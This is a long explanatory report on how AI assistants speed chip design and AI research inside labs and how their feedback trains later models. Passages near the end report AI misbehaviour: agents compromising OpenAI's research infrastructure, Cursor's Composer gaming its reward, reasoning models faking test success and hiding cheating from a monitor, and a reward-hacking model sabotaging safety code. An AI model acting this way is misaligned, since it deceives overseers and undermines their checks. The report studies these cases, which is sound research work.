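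TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, is preparing an AI Design Kit that combines agents with knowledge of its own processes. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* that the company promises faster chip development. A foundry has data that design-software companies lack, such as which layouts cause trouble in production, so its agents might help with problems that RTL benchmarks don't cover.

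Newer firms make bolder claims. Cognichip says its program can cut design times from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*). But if AI reduced three months of RTL work to three days, a two-year chip project would still take about 21 months.

OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, from initial design to tapeout in nine months, and that OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. Developing an advanced chip typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Unlike VerCore, Jalapeño exists as a physical chip, and samples were running in the lab by June 2026.

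OpenAI credits AI, Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between the two companies' engineers for the difference. Neither company has disclosed which tasks the models helped with, and Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. Without a similar project that did not use AI, nobody outside the companies can tell how much time the models saved.

### The lack of controlled studies

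There seems to be no published controlled study of how AI assistants affect chip engineers' productivity. Nvidia's tests of ChipNeMo rated its answers, while VerilogEval and CVDP test models without engineers. The company reports have no comparison group. In Siemens EDA's survey, verification engineers reported higher productivity, but nobody measured it. The randomized trials of software developers are a poor substitute, because in chip engineering code is scarcer, tests are slower and mistakes cost much more.

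A company could run a small, practical experiment on debugging, the most common use of AI in verification. It could randomly choose which failed simulations its engineers may investigate with AI, and record how long they take to find a confirmed cause with and without it. Measuring whether AI brings tapeout forward or prevents respins would be much harder, because few companies finish enough similar chips in a year to compare.

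The experiment would also have to count the time colleagues spend checking the result. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck when their system worked on large designs, as it often is with software agents. The only remedy they had found was to have the human designers think through the limits on speed, power and area before the system starts.

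## Engineering work inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build new language models with help from earlier ones. Their engineers use AI to write code, run experiments and repair the systems that train models, and the companies have published figures on how much of this work AI does. All three sell the tools they describe and choose which results to release, so their reports are case studies by interested parties.

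Outsiders have seen little of the underlying data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

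### Anthropic's staff in August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and studied logs from Claude Code. On average, they used Claude in about 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier, made from memory, were 28% and 20%. Anthropic considered the 50% estimate roughly consistent with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineers adopted Claude Code, though other changes could have contributed to that rise.

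Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This extra work included interactive dashboards, additional documentation and small repairs that had never been urgent. Since they used Claude in about 60% of their work, roughly 16% of all their work was extra. If they counted this extra work in the 50% productivity gain they reported, and if these shares refer to output, they were producing only about 26% more of what they would have done anyway (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26).

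On average, most kinds of task took slightly less time with Claude, but some respondents spent much longer on them, often because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They mostly gave Claude tasks that were dull, self-contained or easy to check, and made decisions about overall design themselves. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of mistake that only an experienced person would recognise.

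According to the logs, these limits were shifting. In six months, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use, and work on new features rose from 14% to 37%. The number of actions Claude took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20.

Anthropic recruited respondents through internal channels and direct outreach, so keen users may have been more likely to answer. They may also have been inclined to speak well of their employer's main product. Anthropic acknowledged that developers in METR's first experiment had overestimated their productivity gains, but suggested that its own staff might be better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

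### Code output by mid-2026

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain.

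The two figures seem inconsistent. If a fifth of the code did not come from Claude, each engineer was merging about 1.6 times as much non-Claude code as they had merged in total in 2024, even though engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Anthropic notes that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software, which probably explains the discrepancy. Claude's share of newly written code may therefore be well above 80%.

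Some of the extra code went into work that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times less common in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so this is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", and the time saved is a poor measure of the fixes' value.

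In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, because a gain that large would imply much faster progress towards powerful AI than its author expects.

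Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. A Claude model graded the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction, so a session with an unnoticed mistake could count as a success.

At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews each proposed code change before anyone merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website. The company gives no figure for false alarms, which would take up engineers' time.

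### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

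This does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Removing 90 avoidable seconds from a 100-second program makes it 10 times as fast, but if engineers have already tuned the program and only 5 seconds are avoidable, the maximum speedup is about 1.05. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative because the starting code stays the same. The comparison with people is less exact, since a researcher with a month to spend might achieve a speedup well above 4.

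A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, gave models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's in 64% of cases. This comparison favored Mythos Preview because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

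Anthropic also gave agents a research project, which was to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

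### Rating how much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that the company would publish such measures regularly.

The method builds on Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal from the research group Epoch AI for tracking the automation of AI research. Epoch AI's list divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Each task is then rated by how much of it AI does. "Leads" is a high rating but does not mean full autonomy, because people still take part.

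The percentage of tasks rated as led by Claude can rise faster than Claude's share of the work. Suppose Claude does 45% of every task in February and 55% in September, and a task counts as led by Claude once Claude does more than half. The percentage of tasks led by Claude would jump from 0% to 100%, although its share of the work rose by only ten percentage points. The rise from under 1% to 26% shows that Claude took a larger role in many tasks, but not that AI now does 26 times as much research.

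Claude also did much of the rating, which makes it practical to rate a lot of work and repeat the exercise. But Claude may judge its own role too generously, and it may miss decisions that researchers made only in conversation. If a newer version of Claude rates more generously than an older one, the share could rise even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could check for these problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers, and by having the same raters judge work from both February and September.

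### Agent hours, attention and junior jobs

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure covers only interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, not those that run entirely on their own. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. An agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent may spend it on a failed approach or on one of several attempts at the same task.

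Output also rose, with commits per engineer at 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. Agents' code was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reverted. This is more favourable than Xia and Miller's finding that agents' lines in open-source projects needed more bug fixes, but counting deletions and reverts could miss small fixes. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so a busy project could have caused both the adoption and the extra code.

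Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now spend about 22% of their time on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them, up from 10%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago.

Accounts of the study differ on how long agents wait for people. According to the Korean summary, agents wait about 80% of the time in interactive sessions, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80% of session delays come from waiting for human input. In an hour-long session with ten minutes of delays, the first version would mean 48 minutes of waiting and the second eight. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, supports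 the first version, writing that agents spend more time waiting than working. He also notes that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because a waiting agent costs far less than an idle employee.

At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The company was growing fast at the time, tripling in size in a year according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. If technical staff also tripled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of junior staff doubled.

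AI probably explains part of the shift in hiring. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical knowledge and coding ability. But a company growing this fast may want experienced people for other reasons, such as leading new teams. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

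### OpenAI's researchers

In mid-August 2026, agents used by OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure covers everyone in the organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure, and most of their agent use.

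The ratio is much lower than the 19 to 1 in Anthropic's research organisation, but the companies may count agent time differently. If an agent starts three others and all four work for an hour, one company might record one hour and another might record four.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. More computing power had also become available, so agents may account for only part of the increase. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Agents could complete longer tasks than before, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

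High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. That share probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because a decision to drop an experiment may take one sentence while the code to run it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Agents can also cause delays. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A count of agent hours or completed tasks would not include this delay.

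### How the companies count AI-written code

Anthropic's 80% is a share of merged lines, and Google's 75% for April 2026 is a share of new code. When Google's chief executive gave the equivalent figure for 2024, he said that engineers had reviewed and accepted the code, which suggests that the figure excluded AI-written code they rejected. Because the definitions differ, a gap of a few percentage points between Google and Anthropic is not evidence that one of them uses AI more. OpenAI's September account of its researchers includes no comparable share.

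### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more specialised than a general coding agent. It searches for better versions of a program when software can score each version automatically. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program, called an evaluator, to test and score each version.

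AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps. It puts some earlier versions from a database, with their scores, into a prompt. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. If the new version is promising, AlphaEvolve adds it to the database, where it can serve as an example in later prompts. The database keeps varied programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search does not get stuck on small changes to one idea. The improvement comes from better examples in the prompts, since the language models do not learn during the search.

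Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large matrices (grids of numbers), which a chip has to split into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules using half of a set of matrix shapes collected from real work, and Google tested the result on the other half. The new rules made the multiplication routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

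Both results can be true because the routine accounts for only part of the training. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so if the overall saving was 1%, the routine had taken up about 5% of the total. Saving one day on a 100-day training run can be worth a lot of money when thousands of chips are running, but the overall gain is far smaller than the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test on a small program.

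AlphaEvolve also rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that Google's TPU chips use in matrix multiplication, removing bits that the circuit did not need. The chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google planned to include it in an upcoming TPU. However, according to Google DeepMind's technical paper, a synthesis tool independently found the same saving later in the design process. The change shows that a language model can simplify real chip code, but it may have made little difference to the finished chip.

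AlphaEvolve depends on a reliable automatic evaluator. It is well suited to finding a faster multiplication routine, for example, because a program can check the answers and measure the time. Making a website easier to use would be a poor fit because nobody can write a quick automatic test for usability.

### Why other companies may get different results

Employees of AI companies can use expensive models without paying for them. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days that would come to more than $150,000, which few other companies would spend on each engineer. Staff also get new models before customers do and can ask the people who built them for help.

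Staff at AI companies are also unusual in that many are highly skilled programmers who understand what language models do badly. Much of their work is code and experiments that software can check, and they have changed their codebases and working methods to suit agents. Wilmers and colleagues consider Anthropic worth studying partly because it has shaped its work so thoroughly around AI, and they suggest it could be a leading indicator for other employers.

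Some of Anthropic's results may spread, because other companies can buy similar models a few months later, often at a lower price. But a newer model does not supply missing tests or make another department approve a change sooner, which is why lead times did not fall for the engineer at Itaú who used four agents.

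## How AI feedback and assistants' work are used to train later models

An AI assistant can influence a later model in four ways. It can judge the outputs of a model in training, which is called AI feedback. Its developer can turn users' decisions to accept or reject its work into a reward. It can produce training material, such as bugs for another model to fix. It can also do engineering work on the training system, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. The first three affect what the later model learns, while engineering work mostly affects how quickly and cheaply it learns.

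### Constitutional AI in 2022

Companies first trained chatbots to behave well by having workers read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, usually tens of thousands of times. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of these workers with a language model. They kept human comparisons of how helpful the answers were, but used no human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. The experiment was about chat, but developers now use many of the same techniques to train coding models.

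The method began with critique and revision. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that invited harmful answers. When it was asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then told the model to identify anything harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer. The new version advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, guided each time by a randomly chosen principle. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers trained another model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

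The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were usually less harmful anyway. With large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might show how the model arrived at a revision.

The newly trained model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model received both, labelled A and B, and chose between them using a principle, such as picking the answer that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded its choice and the probability it gave each letter, scaling the two probabilities to total 100%. For example, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B became 75% and 25%.

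They trained a preference model, which scores answers, on the 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model wrote many answers, the preference model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

### From comparisons to a score

A preference model has to turn judgments about pairs into a score for each answer. The usual formula is

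P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and P(A over B) is the predicted chance that the judge prefers A to B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

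Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judge's labels as closely as possible. If the judge gives A a 75% chance of being better, the ideal difference between the two scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. At 99% it is about 4.6, so an overconfident judge can push the scores far apart even when A and B differ little in quality.

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they let the judging model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually stated which answer was better, so the final probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the ideal difference at about 0.4. The labels still show which answer the judge preferred, but they retain much less information about how strong the preference was.

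In tests with crowdworkers, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than models trained with human labels, and about as helpful. They almost never dodged a question. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models trained with human labels, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, whereas their earlier instructions had led people to reward evasion.

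With too much training, the model also learned to get higher scores from the preference model at the expense of the reader, another example of Goodhart's law. It scolded people, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers about racism. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did drawing on all 16 principles for the labels instead of the same one each time.

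Anthropic still uses a constitution. It published a much longer one in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to create training data for future versions of itself, including rankings of possible responses.

### Tests and written scoring guides

A program can often score code by running tests, so the developer doesn't need a judge. Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times and two attempts pass. A common method gives each passing attempt a reward of 1 and each failing one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs a large supply of tasks that the current model solves only some of the time.

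Tests take few resources to run and don't depend on anyone's taste, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that they work only where somebody can specify a correct result. A test can check whether a login works, but it can't easily check whether the code is readable or whether the agent explained its change honestly.

Developers increasingly score such qualities with a rubric, a written scoring guide that an AI judge applies one criterion at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight. A rubric for a bug fix might give 5 points for removing the cause of the fault, 3 for leaving other functions unchanged and 2 for a clear explanation. A fix that removed the cause and was clearly explained, but changed other functions, would get 7 out of 10. In the paper's framework, a reward from tests is the special case of a rubric with one criterion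 that a program can check.

A developer can use both checkable rewards and rubric rewards in the same training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which the combination did better than either alone. Another study it covers used rubrics to penalise bad mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A judge could also penalise a bug fix that passes its tests by luck.

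Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model, partly on the model's own feedback, according to the company's 2025 technical report. Automatic checks provided the reward for tasks such as coding and mathematics. For open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers using rubrics, and Moonshot used results from the checkable tasks to keep improving the model as a judge.

GitHub has used an automatic grader to train the Copilot model that suggests a developer's next edit. GitHub first trained the model on examples of good edits, but these couldn't teach it what makes an edit bad. This training also couldn't use most of the available code samples, because they had no label. The grader could judge the model's suggestions on unlabelled samples, so the model could train on those too.

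There is some evidence that tests and AI judges catch different mistakes. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), Jain and colleagues had an agent make several attempts at each bug fix and then picked one to submit. Picking with only AI-written tests or only an AI judge solved 42% to 43% of the tasks, while using both solved 51%. The study used these methods to choose between finished attempts, not to train a model, so the gain from combining them in training could be larger or smaller.

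### Users' reactions as a reward

People judge an assistant's work as they use it, without being asked to. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains its completion feature, Tab, on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor gives a simplified example of the reward for its suggestions. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and any further edits it leads to.

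In 2022, Copilot used a small separate model to filter out poor suggestions, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. The model scored suggestions using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and those that scored below 15% were hidden. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing poor ones.

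In this kind of training, the calculation that updates the model is valid only for suggestions from the current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790 and reject about 487 instead of 700.

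Acceptance is an imperfect sign of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that counts a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. This would count a suggestion as rejected if a developer took more than ten seconds to read it, and as accepted even if the user deleted it a minute later. Checking how much of the accepted code survives reduces the second error. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of characters that users accepted and kept by 20%.

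Users' reactions to agents are harder to interpret because users reply in words and edit the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, its agent model. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are small, but they may add up because Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

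Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a bad score on a difficult task by making one. It began to make such calls, until Cursor counted them as failures. Later, the model asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that edits were becoming rarer.

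Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the judges are real users who need their work done, because a frustrated user complains, while in a simulated task a trick just produces a higher score. But in the case of the clarifying questions, Cursor's monitoring caught the problem. Users are also poor judges of faults they can't see. If a developer accepts and keeps code with a hidden security flaw, the model gets the same reward as for safe code.

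### Whose data companies may use

The main tools treat individual and business customers very differently:

| Tool | Individual plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub may train on the data unless the user opts out | GitHub does not train on the data |
| Claude Code | Anthropic may train on the data if the training setting is on | Anthropic does not train on the data unless the customer chooses to share it |
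| Codex | OpenAI may train on the data unless the user opts out | OpenAI does not train on the data unless the customer opts in |
| Cursor | Cursor may train on the data if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced a month in advance that, from April 24, 2026, GitHub may train models on what Copilot users type, what Copilot produces and the surrounding code. GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", but if an individual user has Copilot open in a private project, the code it processes there may become training data. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and said that this raised the acceptance rates of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

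In 2025, Anthropic changed its rule on training models on individual users' conversations. In its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if users turned this on. Under its *Data policies*, Anthropic keeps coding sessions for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

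Even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company train on conversations that the user rates or that the company flags for safety review. The rating survey that sometimes appears in Claude Code is an exception, since Anthropic records only the numeric rating and doesn't train on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or down can likewise make the whole conversation available for training. ChatGPT's general opt-out also doesn't change a separate Codex setting for training on a user's full coding environment.

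Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store code, prompts and edits and train on them when Privacy Mode is off. Turning it on bars both Cursor and the companies whose models it offers from training on the user's code. Administrators can stop team members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

Business customers have stronger protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content", though *Is my data used for model training?* says Anthropic may use sessions that customers send in as feedback or bug reports. Because of these rules, the data on users' reactions probably over-represents students, hobbyists and freelancers, and includes little work on large private codebases. It is also unlikely to make up for the shortage of public chip code, so a chip company may still have to train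 a model on its own archive, as Nvidia did with ChipNeMo.

Customers own what the assistants write for them, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using its services to train competing models. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use Claude's output to train tools that, for example, sort reviews by sentiment or summarise documents, but not to train a general-purpose chatbot. The same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which seems to conflict with those permitted uses, so a cautious company would ask for written permission.

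### Bugs made for training

Real bug fixes are good training tasks, but to build one, a developer needs the faulty code, a working copy of the project and a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. Many projects don't keep all three in usable form, so it is often easier to add a bug to a project that works.

*SWE-smith* (2025) did this on a large scale with Python projects. *BugPilot* (2025) lists SWE-smith's three main ways of making bugs. A program can alter the code by fixed rules, for example by reversing a comparison. A language model can rewrite a function from its description, and may get a detail wrong. A model can also undo an earlier pull request, which brings back the problem it had solved.

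SWE-smith then ran each project's tests and kept a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. About half of the candidates met this condition. The rate was only 35% for rewritten functions, many of which were rejected because the new version worked. The process produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Where a bug needed a problem description, a language model wrote one based on the changed code and the failing tests.

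The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks as an agent and kept about 5,000 of its successful attempts. They then trained an open-weight model to imitate these attempts step by step, including the files Claude read and the commands it ran. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, rose by 33.4 percentage points to 40.2%. This was the best result for an open-weight model in April 2025, though current models score far higher. Because the tasks and Claude's attempts both contributed to the gain, the result does not show how much came from the artificial bugs alone.

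Later researchers tried to make the bugs more realistic. A reversed comparison is usually a fault in one line, while real bugs often appear when someone adds a feature and breaks something elsewhere. BugPilot imitates this by asking an agent to add a feature and keeping the result if it accidentally breaks existing tests. Training on 1,200 of these bugs improved results by about 2 percentage points over training on 3,000 from other collections. A model trained on both BugPilot's bugs and earlier ones scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

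In *SWE-Synth* (2025), agents produced bugs with checkable fixes by imitating the way people debug programs. Models trained on this data scored 2.3 percentage points higher on a smaller version of SWE-bench than models trained on real bugs. The artificial bugs may have an advantage because researchers can make as many as they need, even if each one is less realistic.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) argues that these methods still produce too little variety, since a general language model can invent only the kinds of bug it has learned or copy those in an example. It instead trains a model specifically to make bugs, using past bug fixes that show the same code with and without a fault.

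Companies also train models on synthetic tasks. An unsigned article, *Cursor Composer 2.5 Explained*, reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many of these tasks as its predecessor. In some of them, Cursor deleted a feature from a working project, and the model had to rebuild it.

All these methods depend on projects that already have good tests, because a model can't be rewarded for fixing a bug that no test catches. This makes them hard to copy in chip design, where public testbenches are scarce. AI can also write the missing tests. R2E-Gym generated tests and problem descriptions for existing commits to build more than 8,000 tasks. But if a generated test checks for the wrong behavior, it will reward the model being trained for writing code that behaves that way.

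### Judges that prefer their own style

An AI judge may favour writing that resembles its own. In a 2023 study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and an early Claude model's answers won about 25% more often when Claude was the judge. The researchers had too little data to be sure that this was favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

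Such a bias could grow over time in training. If a model used as a judge gives higher scores to code with long comments, the next model trained on those scores will write longer comments, which human reviewers would have to read, and it may reward even longer ones when it becomes the judge.

Developers can reduce the problem by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, giving it specific criteria instead of asking which answer is better, and checking a sample of its judgments against human ones. They can also use a judge from another model family. This is harder for companies that train general-purpose models, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones, but these companies could use an open-weight judge with a permissive licence.

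### Code that only passes the tests

Rewarding a model for passing tests encourages any change that makes the tests pass. In the login example from the start of this report, an agent could delete the three failing tests or make the code accept every password. The second change would pass if the tests only check that valid users can log in.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a reasoning model that learned during training to end a program early with a code that the test system counted as success, or to make the system skip the tests. A second model caught 95% of these cases when it read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions.

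Baker and colleagues then penalised the model whenever the monitor caught it cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor became less useful. They therefore advise developers not to train directly against the reasoning. It is safer to use the monitor's findings to repair the tests, for instance by closing the early exit. Hidden tests also help, as they did for the chip designs in AIChipBench.

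A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. When later asked to work on the code of a safety research project, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be vulnerable to cheating, so ordinary training may not have this effect. But even a small tendency to sabotage could be harmful in a model that helps to build its successor.

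### Loss of variety

If each model learns only from the output of the previous one, rare patterns can disappear. Suppose 1% of a model's programs use a valuable technique, and the next model trains on 100 of those programs chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the technique is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the new model nor any later model trained only on its output will learn the technique.

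Shumailov and colleagues showed a similar decline in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a random tenth of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

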